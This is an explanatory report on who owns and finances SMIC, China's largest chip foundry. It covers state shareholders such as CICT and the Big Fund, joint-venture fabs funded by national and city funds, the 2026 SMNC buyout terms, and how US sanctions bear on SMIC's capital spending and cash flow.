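# Who owns and finances SMIC: state shareholders, the Big Fund and local government fab ventures

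## Who owns SMIC, and does the state control it?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC, 中芯国际) is mainland China's largest foundry and makes many of the country's most advanced chips. A foundry manufactures chips designed by other firms. Chip factories are called fabs, and each fab runs one or more process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (28nm, 14nm, 7nm), and smaller numbers are more advanced.

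Fabs are expensive and lose their value quickly. A foundry spends most of its capital expenditure, or capex, on buildings and machines, and records that cost over the following years as depreciation. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports depreciation and amortisation of $3.8 billion, about 41% of the year's revenue of $9.3 billion. SMIC's ownership matters partly because a company with costs this large needs owners who will wait for their money.

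The engineer Richard Chang founded SMIC in 2000. The company is headquartered in Shanghai but incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 2004 and in Shanghai since 2020; a New York listing ended in 2019. SMIC ranks second by 2025 sales among pure-play foundries, firms whose main business is making other companies' chips, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026), which cites SMIC's interim report. Only Taiwan's TSMC is bigger. If Samsung, which also makes chips of its own design, is included, SMIC ranks third, as it does in Morningstar's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp*.

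### The share register in mid-2026

State-linked investors own about a quarter of SMIC, as far as anyone can trace. The two most important are China Information and Communication Technology Group (CICT), a state-owned maker of telecoms equipment, and the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the Big Fund), the central government's main vehicle for buying into chip companies. The Big Fund has three separately incorporated phases, and the first two own SMIC shares.

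The table lists the named holders with state links at 30 June 2026, using the share counts in SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). It adds each owner's Shanghai-traded A shares to its Hong Kong shares.

| Holder | Who stands behind it | Shares | % of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICT | Central government | 1,155,513,450 | 13.50 |
| Big Fund I | Finance Ministry and other state investors | 582,332,707 | 6.80 |
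| Big Fund II | Finance Ministry and other state investors | 127,458,120 | 1.49 |
| Beijing Semiconductor Manufacturing and Equipment Equity Investment Center | Limited partnership; SMIC does not class it as state-owned | 100,502,830 | 1.17 |
| Beijing E-town International Investment and Development | A Beijing development zone | 64,210,141 | 0.75 |
| Guoxin Investment | Central government, through China Reform Holdings | 43,375,773 | 0.51 |
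| Zhongguancun Development Group | Beijing city | 12,562,853 | 0.15 |
| Beijing Industrial Development Investment Management | Beijing city | 12,562,853 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | | **2,098,518,727** | **24.51** |

The base is 8,560,805,995 shares in issue.

The table's entry for the Beijing Semiconductor Manufacturing and Equipment centre is doubtful. The centre was one of five investors that received new A shares from SMIC in June 2026. SMIC classes the other four as state-owned but lists the centre as a non-state domestic holder. The centre's full name in 中芯国际's *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026), the company's report on that share issue, shows that it is a limited partnership. Local governments in China often invest in chips through such partnerships, sometimes with a private firm as manager, so SMIC's classification doesn't show whether the centre has public money. Without the centre, the total is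 23.3%.

The largest registered shareholder is HKSCC Nominees Limited, with 4,692,939,101 shares, or 54.82%. It belongs to the Hong Kong stock exchange and holds shares in custody for the clients of banks and brokers, who are the real owners. HKSCC also holds CICT's and the Big Fund's Hong Kong shares, but SMIC leaves these out of the 54.82% because the two investors have declared them. With those shares included, HKSCC holds 99.78% of all SMIC's Hong Kong shares. The 54.82% is therefore not one owner's stake, and it can't be treated as foreign or private ownership.

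This also means the total in the table is closer to a minimum than a full count. Hong Kong law requires shareholders to disclose their holdings only when they reach 5% of a class of voting shares, and SMIC names only its ten largest holders and those with shares under a lock-up. A state investor with a smaller stake could be in the custodian's pool or further down the Shanghai register without being named. The bank names on the register, however, could make state ownership look larger than it is. China Merchants Bank, for example, is listed tenth, but only on behalf of an index fund.

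Cao (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Big Fund had become SMIC's third-largest shareholder. The fund ranks third if the custodian is counted as the largest shareholder, but second, after CICT, among disclosed owners.

Big Fund I's stake in SMIC is easier to track by share count than by percentage, because the published percentages use different bases. The fund's holding grew from 382.9 million shares (4.79%) at the end of 2025 to 582.3 million six months later, but the reported percentages appear to show a fall of about a quarter, from 9.25% in SMIC's annual report to 6.80% in its interim report. The 9.25% figure counts 357 million A shares that SMIC had agreed to issue but had not yet issued, and divides by a total that excludes them. A June notice from 中芯国际 (2026) gives a third figure, 14.03%, which is the fund's portion of the A shares alone.

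### How the state came in, and what it has sold

SMIC began with a mix of foreign investors and companies owned by the city of Shanghai, not as a state company. Central government enterprises began investing in November 2008, when SMIC was losing money during the financial crisis. Datang, a state-owned telecoms group best known for China's home-grown 3G standard, agreed to pay about $172 million for new shares amounting to about 16.6% of the company. Datang became the largest shareholder and, through its parent, still is. It holds the shares through a Hong Kong subsidiary that it set up in December 2008 with a registered capital of HK$1,000.

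In 2018 the government merged Datang's parent with a Wuhan telecoms group, the owner of the optical-equipment maker FiberHome, to form CICT. The merger changed the ownership of Datang, a SMIC shareholder, without requiring any SMIC shares to change hands.

The Big Fund followed in 2015, buying new Hong Kong shares for about HK$3.1 billion. CICT and the newly created Big Fund II then took part in the July 2020 Shanghai listing as strategic investors, which meant that shares were reserved for them and they agreed not to sell those shares for up to twelve months. Big Fund II bought 127.5 million shares at the issue price of 27.46 yuan, for a total of 3.5 billion yuan. It still holds the same number, worth about 14 billion yuan at the closing price of 111.72 yuan that 文 gives for 12 November 2026.

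Big Fund I, by contrast, cut its Hong Kong holding by 234 million shares in 2025 and by another 158 million in the first half of 2026, a total of almost two thirds of what it owned there at the start of 2025. Its direct stake in SMIC rose over the same period only because SMIC paid it in A shares for its part of SMNC, a Beijing subsidiary that makes older-generation chips. Big Fund I cannot sell those A shares until the lock-up ends on 23 June 2027.

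CICT also sold 42 million Hong Kong shares in the first half of 2026, after adding 8 million the year before. Its stake fell from 14.97% to 13.50%. The sales explain only about a third of that drop, and the rest is dilution, mostly from the new A shares.

State-linked holders together own more SMIC shares than they did at the end of 2025, and Guoxin Investment alone added 39 million, so the state does not appear to be reducing its stake overall. But different arms of the state were buying and selling the stock in the same half-year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single state owner that buys and never sells.

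### The Big Fund

The government set up the first phase of the Big Fund in 2014, and it raised 138.7 billion yuan. Phase II followed in 2019 with 204.1 billion, and phase III in 2024 with 344 billion, more than the first two combined. The Finance Ministry is the largest shareholder in each phase. Other shareholders include the investment arm of China Development Bank (the state's main policy lender), state-owned companies such as China Tobacco, and investment companies owned by cities and provinces. The six biggest state-owned banks joined in phase III, with about a third of its capital.

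The Big Fund's phases are companies whose shareholders expect their money back. The plan for phase I gave it roughly five years to invest and five to recover its capital, with another five in reserve. On that timetable, it should have been selling since about 2019. SMIC has never paid a cash dividend on its ordinary shares, so the fund can earn a return on its stake in the listed company only by selling shares.

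The Big Fund has two jobs, building up an industry and making a return, and they can conflict. Phase I has sold its liquid Hong Kong shares while accepting new locked-up ones, which fits a fund that is trying to do both. It would have no reason to sell the Hong Kong shares if its only aim were to build up the industry, while a fund seeking only a return would take its profit when the share price is high.

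The Big Fund's three phases are separate on paper, but the same people run much of them. Sino IC Capital manages phases I and II under contract. In mid-2026, four directors of phase I also sat on the board of phase II, and the same two supervisors served both. Huang Dengshan is a vice president of all three phases. Phases I and II together hold 8.29% of SMIC, although SMIC's table of large shareholders does not combine their stakes.

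Concentrating so much money in one management company caused problems. In the summer of 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities announced investigations into the fund's president and several current and former executives of Sino IC Capital, including a former president. Two years later the government launched Phase III, the fund's largest phase yet, which has put much of its money into separate partnerships with different managers. These include Sino IC Capital and an arm of the State Development and Investment Corporation, another central state-owned group. Splitting the work makes it harder for one small circle to decide everything, but officials and financiers are still choosing among companies whose success they will later have to report on. Sino IC Capital still manages the two phases that own SMIC shares.

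### Does the state control SMIC?

SMIC states in its annual report that it has neither a controlling shareholder nor a de facto controller. It says that no shareholder holds 30%, has nominated half or more of the directors, or has enough votes to decide the election of more than half of the board. It also says that its large shareholders have no relationship with one another and do not act in concert. SMIC repeated the conclusion in June 2026, after the Big Fund received its new A shares.

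This seems right as a statement about individual shareholders, but it covers almost nothing else. CICT answers to the State Council's agency for state-owned enterprises, and the Big Fund's largest shareholder is the Finance Ministry. The agency and the ministry belong to the same government. Under Chinese company law, two state-controlled enterprises do not count as related merely because the state controls both. That rule is sensible in a country where the state owns thousands of companies that compete with each other, but it means that a finding of "no relationship" does not show whether CICT and the Big Fund would vote the same way if Beijing cared about the result.

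The board's membership is better evidence of whether the state controls SMIC. Its nine members are an executive chairman, four non-executive directors and four independent directors. SMIC lists the posts its directors hold elsewhere, and by those posts the four non-executives divide evenly.

- **Chen Shanzhi**, on the board since 2009, is a vice general manager of CICT.
- **Lu Guoqing** was CICT's chairman and Communist Party secretary until March 2025.
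- **Yang Lumin** is president of Sino IC Capital and deputy secretary of its party committee. He also sits on the board of Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory.
- **Huang Dengshan** spent 25 years at the Finance Ministry before joining the Big Fund. He is also a director of SMSC, SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary for 14nm and more advanced chips.

CICT very likely nominated the first two and the Big Fund the other two, although the posts these four hold don't prove it. SMIC pays none of the four a salary, and reports that all four receive pay from parties connected to it.

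Four of the nine seats is one short of a majority, but the chairman, Liu Xunfeng, could supply the fifth vote. He used to be chairman and party secretary of Shanghai Huayi, a chemicals group owned by the city of Shanghai, and he is a member of the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory body. Some senior managers have state backgrounds too. The company secretary, Guo Guangli, was previously chief accountant of Datang and a member of its party committee, and the head of finance held similar posts at a state nuclear power company. The two co-chief executives, however, are chip engineers who have run the company since 2017, and neither of their official biographies mentions a party post.

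The state shareholders' voting power at shareholder meetings is probably greater than the 24.5% in the table, because many small shareholders never vote. If holders of 60% of the shares took part in a meeting, that stake would carry about 41% of the votes, far more than any other organised bloc. CICT can also demand an extraordinary meeting by itself, because SMIC's articles set the threshold at 10%. The two Big Fund phases together hold less than that.

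The large shareholders' influence over SMIC has limits. They have undertaken to follow the listing rules on abstaining from votes on SMIC's dealings with them, which leaves those decisions to the other shareholders. CICT and the Big Fund have also promised not to interfere in management "beyond" their authority, though this wording preserves their ordinary rights as shareholders. There is little sign that CICT uses SMIC as a captive supplier. In the first half of 2026, SMIC sold $11 million of goods and services to Datang and its related companies, or 0.2% of revenue.

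There is less documented state influence outside the boardroom, and it is more diffuse. SMIC names two State Council policies, from 2011 and 2020, that give chip companies favourable treatment in tax, finance and research, and it warns investors that a change in such policies would hurt it. The chairman's letter for 2025 uses the vocabulary of a state-owned enterprise, with references to cultivating "young cadres" and a call for the company to "serve the overall interests". None of this shows the government ordering a particular fab or choosing a particular customer. Such orders would not normally appear in a stock-exchange filing, so their absence there is weak evidence that none exist.

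SMIC is not legally state-controlled, but saying it has no controller is misleading in practice. State bodies are the only organised owners, people from those bodies hold almost half the board seats, and it is difficult to imagine SMIC taking a major decision that the central government firmly opposed. However, the public evidence doesn't show that the government makes SMIC's ordinary decisions.

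In December 2020 the US Defense Department added SMIC to its list of companies that it considered to be owned or controlled by the Chinese military. Later that month the Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which means that exporters need a licence to supply it with controlled goods. The department cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in China's military-industrial complex. SMIC denied having any relationship with the Chinese military and said that it makes chips only for civilian and commercial uses.

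The share register can't settle this dispute. No military body appears among the named owners, which counts against the Defense Department's wording if "owned" is taken literally. But the Commerce Department's charge concerns customers and dealings, and a company can supply an army without belonging to it. SMIC's annual report shows one personal link. Lu Guoqing, who was still on SMIC's board in August 2026, has been an external director of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation since June 2025. That state-owned group's business includes military radar and electronics. Sharing a director is a reason to doubt that there is no connection of any kind, but it isn't evidence that SMIC makes chips for weapons.

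## How do national and city funds pay for SMIC's fabs?

State funds have put far more money into SMIC's subsidiaries than into SMIC itself. The Big Fund's first purchase of SMIC shares, in 2015, cost about $400 million. Outside investors have since committed at least $8.1 billion to one subsidiary, SMSC, most of it from the Big Fund and funds linked to the city of Shanghai.

### The joint-venture model

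SMIC first sets up a subsidiary for a single fab. For example, it created SMSC in December 2016, and a year later SMSC had assets of only $209 million, mostly cash and balances with other SMIC companies. State funds then buy new equity from the subsidiary, which spends the money on buildings and machines. The subsidiary's registered capital is the total equity that all its owners have committed to pay in.

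SMIC appoints most of the subsidiary's directors and runs its fab. Because SMIC controls the subsidiary, accounting rules require SMIC to consolidate it, including all of its revenue, costs, assets and debts in SMIC's own accounts. A separate line, non-controlling interests, shows how much of the equity and profit belongs to the other investors. The funds sell their stakes years later, and SMIC is the most natural buyer.

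The arrangement lets SMIC control a fab while paying for only part of it. In *Discloseable and Connected Transactions* (2018), a circular to shareholders about SMSC, SMIC argued that the partnership would bring in advanced production sooner and spare it a large cash outlay. The partners also share the early losses, which are common because depreciation on a new fab begins before it runs at full capacity. In return, SMIC gives up part of the profit once the fab matures, and it may later have to pay much more for the funds' stakes than the funds did.

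The main advantage for the funds is probably that they know what their money will build. Investing in SMSC comes close to guaranteeing a 14nm fab in Shanghai, which buying SMIC's listed shares would not. The risk is that they hold minority stakes in a company run by SMIC and, because it is unlisted, have no market on which to sell them. A city government may mind this less than a financial investor would, since it gets the factory whether or not the stake makes money.

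### SMSC, from 2018 to 2025

The 2018 agreement raised SMSC's registered capital from $210 million to $3.5 billion. SMIC committed $1.75 billion for a 50.1% stake, Big Fund I $946.5 million for 27.04%, and the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (Shanghai IC Fund I) $800 million for 22.86%. The planned fab would make 35,000 wafers a month and require an estimated total investment of $10.24 billion, so the equity covered only about a third of the cost. The partners expected the rest to come from SMSC's own cash flow, borrowing or further contributions, but nobody was legally required to provide it.

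Before Big Fund I paid its contribution, it required the Shanghai authorities to approve a subsidy to SMSC for at least five years, worth at least 4% of that contribution each year. That is at least $38 million a year, or $189 million in total. The subsidy went to SMSC, so it didn't guarantee the fund a return, but it supported the value of the fund's stake at the city's expense. The condition is an example of the central and local governments bargaining over a project that both wanted.

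In 2020 the partners raised the registered capital to $6.5 billion. Big Fund II took up $1.5 billion of the increase, and SMIC and a second Shanghai fund took up $750 million each. SMIC's share fell to 38.5%, just above the 37.6% that the two Big Fund phases held together.

SMIC (2025) announced the largest round on 29 December 2025, an agreement to put another $7.778 billion into SMSC. The newswire Zhitong Finance (2025) named the new investors.

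| Holder | Stake before (%) | New cash ($ million) | Stake after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 38.52 | 3,663 | 41.56 |
| Big Fund I | 14.56 | 0 | 9.39 |
| Big Fund II | 23.08 | 0 | 14.89 |
| Big Fund III | 0 | 1,832 | 8.36 |
| Shanghai IC Fund I | 12.31 | 0 | 7.94 |
| Shanghai IC Fund II | 11.54 | 835 | 11.25 |
| Taixin Dingji | 0 | 1,215 | 5.55 |
| Shanghai pilot fund | 0 | 233 | 1.06 |
| **Total** | **100** | **7,778** | **100** |

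SMIC's stake in SMSC rose because it supplied 47% of the new cash. The three Big Fund phases now hold 32.6% together, five percentage points less than the first two held before. So although outside investors are providing $4.1 billion, the round doesn't suggest that the state is gradually taking over SMSC.

The investors paid about $2.17 for each dollar of SMSC's registered capital. Of their cash, $3.58 billion counts as registered capital and the other $4.2 billion goes into the capital reserve. The price implies that SMSC was worth about $14.1 billion before the investment and $21.9 billion after it. Big Fund I paid one dollar per dollar of registered capital in 2018, so its stake has more than doubled in value on paper. However, SMIC and a few mostly state-backed funds negotiated the price among themselves, and an outside buyer might have offered less.

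The agreement required the investors to pay 40% by the end of 2025, two days after they signed, and the other 60% by the end of 2026. The second instalment is about $4.7 billion, of which SMIC owes $2.2 billion.

### How SMIC controls SMSC with 41.56%

SMIC's control of SMSC depends on the board. In 2018 SMIC could appoint three of SMSC's five directors, including the chairman, and was responsible for daily operations. Big Fund I and Shanghai IC Fund I appointed one director each. The 2025 agreement divides seven seats four, one, one and one. The four are almost certainly SMIC's, since it is by far the largest shareholder and still treats SMSC as a subsidiary. With that majority, SMIC wouldn't need any other investor to promise to vote with it on ordinary business.

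SMIC has less power over larger decisions. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes to change a company's registered capital or articles of association. SMIC can block such a change but can't pass one alone. The Big Fund's three phases together hold just under the third of the votes needed to block a change, and even the small Shanghai pilot fund's votes would take them past it. In practice, SMIC can run the fab as it likes but needs state investors to agree before it can raise more equity for the fab.

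### Who are the new investors?

Besides Big Fund III, the round brought in the Shanghai pilot fund and Taixin Dingji. The pilot fund is probably the "Leading IC" fund of a Shanghai state investment company, as "pilot" and "leading" look like translations of the same Chinese word. TrendForce's *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B* (2026) reports a 4.5 billion yuan investment by that fund in another Shanghai chip fund, which suggests that the city is preparing for more rounds of this kind.

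Taixin Dingji's owners are harder to identify, although it is contributing more than the two Shanghai funds in the round combined. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that China's six largest state-owned banks had joined the SMSC investment alongside Big Fund III. No bank is among SMSC's eight direct shareholders, but the banks own about a third of Big Fund III. This gives them an indirect interest of nearly 3% in SMSC, which alone could explain the report. They may also have invested in Taixin Dingji, but there is no good confirmation of this, so it is safer to treat its ownership as unknown.

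### Beijing, Lin-gang and the other cities

SMIC used the same model for two much larger fabs at older nodes. One, which belongs to a subsidiary called SMBC, is in Beijing. The other, SMOC, is in Lin-gang, a development zone on the edge of Shanghai. The table compares their founding terms with the 2018 plan for SMSC.

| | SMSC (Shanghai) | SMBC (Beijing) | SMOC (Lin-gang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside partners | Big Fund I, Shanghai IC Fund I | Big Fund II (24.49%), E-Town (24.51%) | An investor chosen by Shanghai's government |
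| SMIC's stake | 50.1% | 51% | At least 51% |
| Registered capital | $3.5 billion | $5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Planned investment | $10.24 billion | $7.6 billion | $8.87 billion |
| Planned wafers a month | 35,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Node | 14nm and more advanced | 28nm and older | 28nm and older |

The figures for SMBC come from SMM's *SMIC Holdings, National Integrated Circuit Fund II and Yizhuang State Investment jointly* (2020) and the news site Shine, and those for SMOC come from Evertiq's *SMIC adds USD 8.9 billion investment in Shanghai*. Shine describes the Beijing fab as "28-nanometer or more advanced", which is probably a mistranslation, because Chinese announcements use "28nm and above" for line widths of 28nm or larger, meaning older technology. Evertiq uses that wording for the Lin-gang fab.

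Under these plans, each wafer of monthly capacity costs about $290,000 at SMSC and between $76,000 and $89,000 at the other two ventures. That gap helps explain why SMIC let its stake fall below half only at SMSC. But the older nodes also matter to the state. The other two ventures have a combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, slightly more than SMSC's after the 2025 round.

SMIC also has fabs in Shenzhen and Tianjin, where a separate subsidiary, SMTC, carries the name of the city's Xiqing district.

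Beijing's partner, E-Town, belongs to the finance bureau of the development zone where SMIC has its Beijing fabs. It owns a quarter of SMBC, was a shareholder in SMNC until 2026, and now holds SMIC A shares. It also owns 10.13% of Big Fund I, which in turn owned 10.53% of Shanghai IC Fund I in 2018. Because each level of government has invested in the other's funds, dividing the money into "national" and "city" is a little misleading.

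Cities can also support fabs in ways other than equity. The bodies that negotiated the Beijing and Lin-gang ventures for the local side also run the zones, so they are well placed to help with land, buildings and utilities. The best-documented case of non-equity support is the subsidy that Big Fund I demanded for SMSC.

### How the funds get out: SMNC

SMNC, the Beijing subsidiary that SMIC set up in 2013, is the first of these ventures with a full exit. It makes 65nm to 28nm chips and runs at nearly full capacity. Big Fund I invested in 2016, according to Caixin Global (2025). By 2025 SMIC held 51%, Big Fund I 32% and four Beijing investors 17%.

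In June 2026 SMIC bought the 49% held by outside investors for 40.6 billion yuan. Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026) calls it the largest acquisition in the history of China's foundry industry. SMIC paid entirely in stock, issuing 547 million new A shares to the five sellers at 74.20 yuan each.

SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction* (2026), the circular for the shareholder vote, shows who owns the most obscure seller, the Beijing Semiconductor Manufacturing and Equipment centre. A fund that ultimately belongs to Beijing's state-assets commission holds about 51% of the centre, while a private businessman, Jiang Mingming, owns the firm that manages it. Because most of its money is public, the centre belongs among SMIC's state-linked shareholders.

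The deal needed two prices, one for SMNC and one for the SMIC shares that would pay for it.

The appraiser valued SMNC by comparing it with three listed Chinese chipmakers. After adjustment for differences between the companies, their average ratio of enterprise value (roughly, shares plus debt minus cash) to EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) was 10.35. Multiplying SMNC's EBITDA of 6.04 billion yuan by that ratio valued the business at 62.5 billion. Cash and non-operating assets of 20.4 billion brought the total to 82.9 billion, and SMIC paid exactly 49% of that.

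The result is almost twice SMNC's book value of 41.8 billion yuan. The appraiser also estimated that rebuilding SMNC's assets would cost 65.3 billion yuan. Using that figure would have saved SMIC 8.6 billion yuan. The appraiser reasonably preferred the higher valuation because a list of assets leaves out staff, know-how and customer relationships. The choice of comparison companies also affected the price. Only one of the three, Nexchip, is mainly a foundry making 12-inch wafers, as SMNC is. Its adjusted multiple was 8.74, and using it alone would have cut the price by about 4.8 billion yuan.

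Chinese rules let a listed company pay for assets with new shares priced at no less than 80% of its recent average share price. The company can average over the 20, 60 or 120 trading days before the board first announces the deal. For SMIC, the three minimums were 79.65, 76.00 and 74.20 yuan, and the parties agreed on the lowest. At 79.65 yuan, SMIC would have issued 37 million fewer shares.

The parties fixed this price in September 2025 with no adjustment for later market moves, and the stock then rose. It closed at 122.50 yuan on 29 December, when they settled the final terms, so the issue price was 39.4% below the market price. At that day's close, the new shares were worth 67 billion yuan, while the appraiser had valued the stake they were exchanged for at 40.6 billion.

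These terms may have been unfair to SMIC's other shareholders, because the sellers did well on both prices. They got the higher of two valuations for SMNC and the lowest permitted price for SMIC's shares. SMNC's price included no discount for the sale of a minority stake, and the sellers gave no guarantee of SMNC's future profits. SMIC's independent financial adviser, Rainbow Capital, defended the share price by pointing to five similar deals with discounts of 20% to 24% from the 120-day average. But those companies were pricing under the same rule, so the comparison shows that the discount was normal but is weak evidence that it was fair.

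The best argument for the terms is that SMIC was paying with very expensive shares. Even at 74.20 yuan a share, SMIC would have been valued at about 130 times its annual profit, based on the first half of 2025, while the price for SMNC was about 36 times profit on a similar basis. Because of that gap, the deal raises SMIC's earnings per share, even though the new shares make up 6.4% of the enlarged company. SMIC also now keeps all of SMNC's cash, which analysts cited by TrendForce expect to help pay for newer fabs.

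SMIC's Hong Kong shares, which made up three quarters of the total before the deal, traded at an average of HK$67.33 in the 125 trading days to 22 January 2026. That was roughly 61 yuan, well below the price at which the sellers received their A shares. The comparison isn't perfect, because investors can't swap Hong Kong shares for A shares and the sellers can eventually sell at Shanghai prices. Still, a Hong Kong shareholder would find it hard to argue that SMIC issued the new shares too cheaply.

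The terms look generous to the state sellers but not clearly bad for everyone else. SMIC might have got a better price by bargaining harder, and its shareholders had limited power to make it do so. Big Fund I couldn't vote on the deal, and the two directors it had nominated, Yang Lumin and Huang Dengshan, abstained from the board vote. But CICT, with 15% of the shares, was free to vote as an independent shareholder, even though the central government backs both CICT and Big Fund I.

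Big Fund I has not finished its exit. After a decade in SMNC, it exchanged an unlisted stake for 357 million SMIC A shares, which it cannot sell until June 2027. SMIC issued the shares at a total value of 26.5 billion yuan, and they were worth about 40 billion at the closing price on 12 November 2026. The fund's final return will depend on the share price after the lock-up and on how far its own selling pushes that price down.

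SMSC's outside investors will presumably want SMIC to buy them out in a similar deal one day. At the price they agreed to in December 2025, their 58.4% stake would cost SMIC about $12.8 billion in cash or new shares.

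## How much of SMIC's spending under sanctions depends on the state?

From 2020 to 2025 SMIC spent about $39.5 billion on capex, almost as much as its total revenue of $40.2 billion. No foundry could fund that from its own earnings, and state funds supplied a large part of the difference. SMIC needed them less in the first nine months of 2026, when its operations brought in $4.4 billion, nearly enough to cover its capex of $4.5 billion.

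### What the sanctions restrict

Most US sanctions on SMIC limit what it can buy, and only a few limit how it can raise money.

| Measure | Start | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | December 2020 | Buying: suppliers need a US licence to sell SMIC controlled goods, software or technology |
| Advanced-chip rules | October 2022 | Buying: US equipment, and support from US engineers, for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips |
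| "Footnote 5" of the Entity List | December 2024 | Buying: some equipment made outside the US with US technology |
| Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies | 2021 | Raising money: Americans may not buy SMIC's publicly traded securities |
| Outbound investment rules | January 2025 | Raising money: Americans may not put equity into Chinese makers of advanced chips |

When the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020, it said it would normally refuse licences for items needed only for chips at 10nm and below, and would judge other applications case by case. SMIC could therefore keep buying many of the machines it needed for older nodes.

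Footnote 5 restricted some of the sales that foreign suppliers could still make to SMIC. SMIC says it applies to "some of its affiliated companies", so it may not cover the whole group. It also exempts exports from Japan and the Netherlands, the most important foreign suppliers, which have their own controls.

The two financial measures matter less because most of SMIC's new money is Chinese. Neither stops a state fund from buying equity in a subsidiary or a Chinese bank from lending. In its August 2026 report, SMIC named no new US listing since 2024 but warned that licence reviews could become stricter.

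### Capex since 2019

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Capex as % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65 |
| 2020 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 146 |
| 2021 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 83 |
| 2022 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 88 |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 119 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 91 |
| 2025 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 87 |
| 2026, nine months | 8.7 | 4.5 | 52 |

The annual figures are from SMIC's yearly results. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are from the results SMIC (2026) published in August, and those for the third quarter are from 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a news report on the 12 November results.

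SMIC's capex nearly tripled in 2020, when its Shanghai listing raised about 53 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) five months before the company went on the Entity List. Sanctions did not reduce its spending after that, and may at times have increased it. In November 2022, a month after the advanced-chip rules came out, SMIC raised that year's capex plan from $5 billion to $6.6 billion, according to Reuters' *SMIC reports 35% rise in Q3 revenue, lifts capital expenditure plan* (2022). The timing is consistent with SMIC ordering machines early in case it couldn't get them later.

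### Where the cash came from

SMIC's cash-flow statement, unlike its capex figures, shows who paid for its spending. The statements for the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 are very different.

| $ million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 909 | 3,207 |
| Paid for plant and equipment | −3,419 | −2,853 |
| **Surplus or shortfall** | **−2,509** | **354** |
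| New equity from outside investors in subsidiaries | 277 | 1,793 |
| Net borrowing | 320 | 1,019 |
| Put into associates | −78 | −958 |

Associates are companies that SMIC can influence but doesn't control.

In the first half of 2025, cash from SMIC's operations covered barely a quarter of its equipment spending, leaving it $2.5 billion short. New outside equity and borrowing supplied only $0.6 billion, and SMIC covered most of the rest by drawing down its cash and deposits by $2 billion. New state money therefore covered only a small part of the shortfall. But SMIC had built up the cash it drew down partly from share sales, loans and earlier payments by the state funds.

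A year later, SMIC's cash from operations exceeded its spending on equipment by $354 million. It still raised $2.8 billion from outside equity and net borrowing. Its cash balance rose by $2.2 billion, and it invested almost $1 billion more in associates.

SMIC probably received the equity that half-year because investors had already signed agreements to provide it, not because it needed the money. Big Fund II put in $558 million, which matches the entire first-quarter inflow. The second-quarter inflow was $1,234 million, exactly 30% of the $4,115 million that outside investors had promised SMSC in December 2025. They had apparently paid half of their second instalment by June, which leaves another $1.2 billion due by the end of the year.

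SMIC could have bought the same machines in the first half of 2026 without any new state money, so the common claim that the state sustains its capex is out of date in that sense. But the claim fairly describes how SMIC built the fabs that now produce its cash. In 2020 and 2023 capex exceeded revenue, so outside money or savings had to pay for some of it.

The surplus also depends on counting only the bills SMIC had paid. Its capex for the half-year, which includes equipment it had received but not yet paid for, was $3.4 billion, and operations fell $0.2 billion short of covering that.

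### Will the improvement last?

Operating cash flow rose by $2.3 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but part of that increase probably won't last. Only about $0.8 billion of it came from higher earnings before depreciation. The other $1.5 billion came mostly from working capital, the money tied up in inventory and unpaid bills. Working capital and similar items absorbed $1.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and released $0.2 billion a year later.

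This partly reversed in the third quarter of 2026. 凤凰网 reports that working capital and other items absorbed $756 million, as customers owed SMIC more and its inventories grew. Operating cash flow halved from the previous quarter to $1.18 billion. It still exceeded capex, but only because capex was so low, at $1.09 billion. In the third quarter of 2025, SMIC had capex of $2.39 billion and operating cash flow of $0.94 billion, according to Quartr's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International (981) Q3 2025 earnings summary*.

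SMIC may also have moved some of its investment out of the capex figures. It invested $1.31 billion in associates in the third quarter but did not disclose which ones. Adding that to the quarter's capex gives $2.40 billion, almost exactly the capex of a year earlier. Some of SMIC's associates are investment funds, so the money may not have gone toward new fabs.

However, SMIC's commitments to buy machinery fell from $10.7 billion to $5.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than its $3.4 billion of capex can explain. It also removed $720 million of plant and equipment from its books under "disposals and others", but received less than $2 million in cash from disposals. This may be because SMIC transferred equipment and orders to a company outside the group. If so, its need for outside capital hasn't fallen as much as the accounts suggest. With the payments to associates included, SMIC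 was about $2.4 billion short over the nine months.

There is a good case that SMIC could pay for most of its capital spending from its own operations. Excluding changes in working capital, they generated about $1.9 billion in the third quarter. Four such quarters would bring in $7.8 billion, close to the record capital spending of 2025. The broker Caitong Securities, whose forecast 文 cites, expects revenue to grow from $12.3 billion in 2026 to $16.2 billion in 2028.

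SMIC expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 29.9% to between 26% and 28% in the fourth quarter. Its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun forecast higher sales but also rising depreciation and material costs, according to 第一财经's *中芯国际联合CEO赵海军：第四季度淡季不淡 预计出货量保持稳健* (2026).

SMIC can probably now pay for a moderate level of capital spending by itself. Another expansion on the scale of 2023 to 2025 would leave it with little margin for a bad year, and it would likely seek money from the state funds again.

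### Why so much cash leaves so little profit

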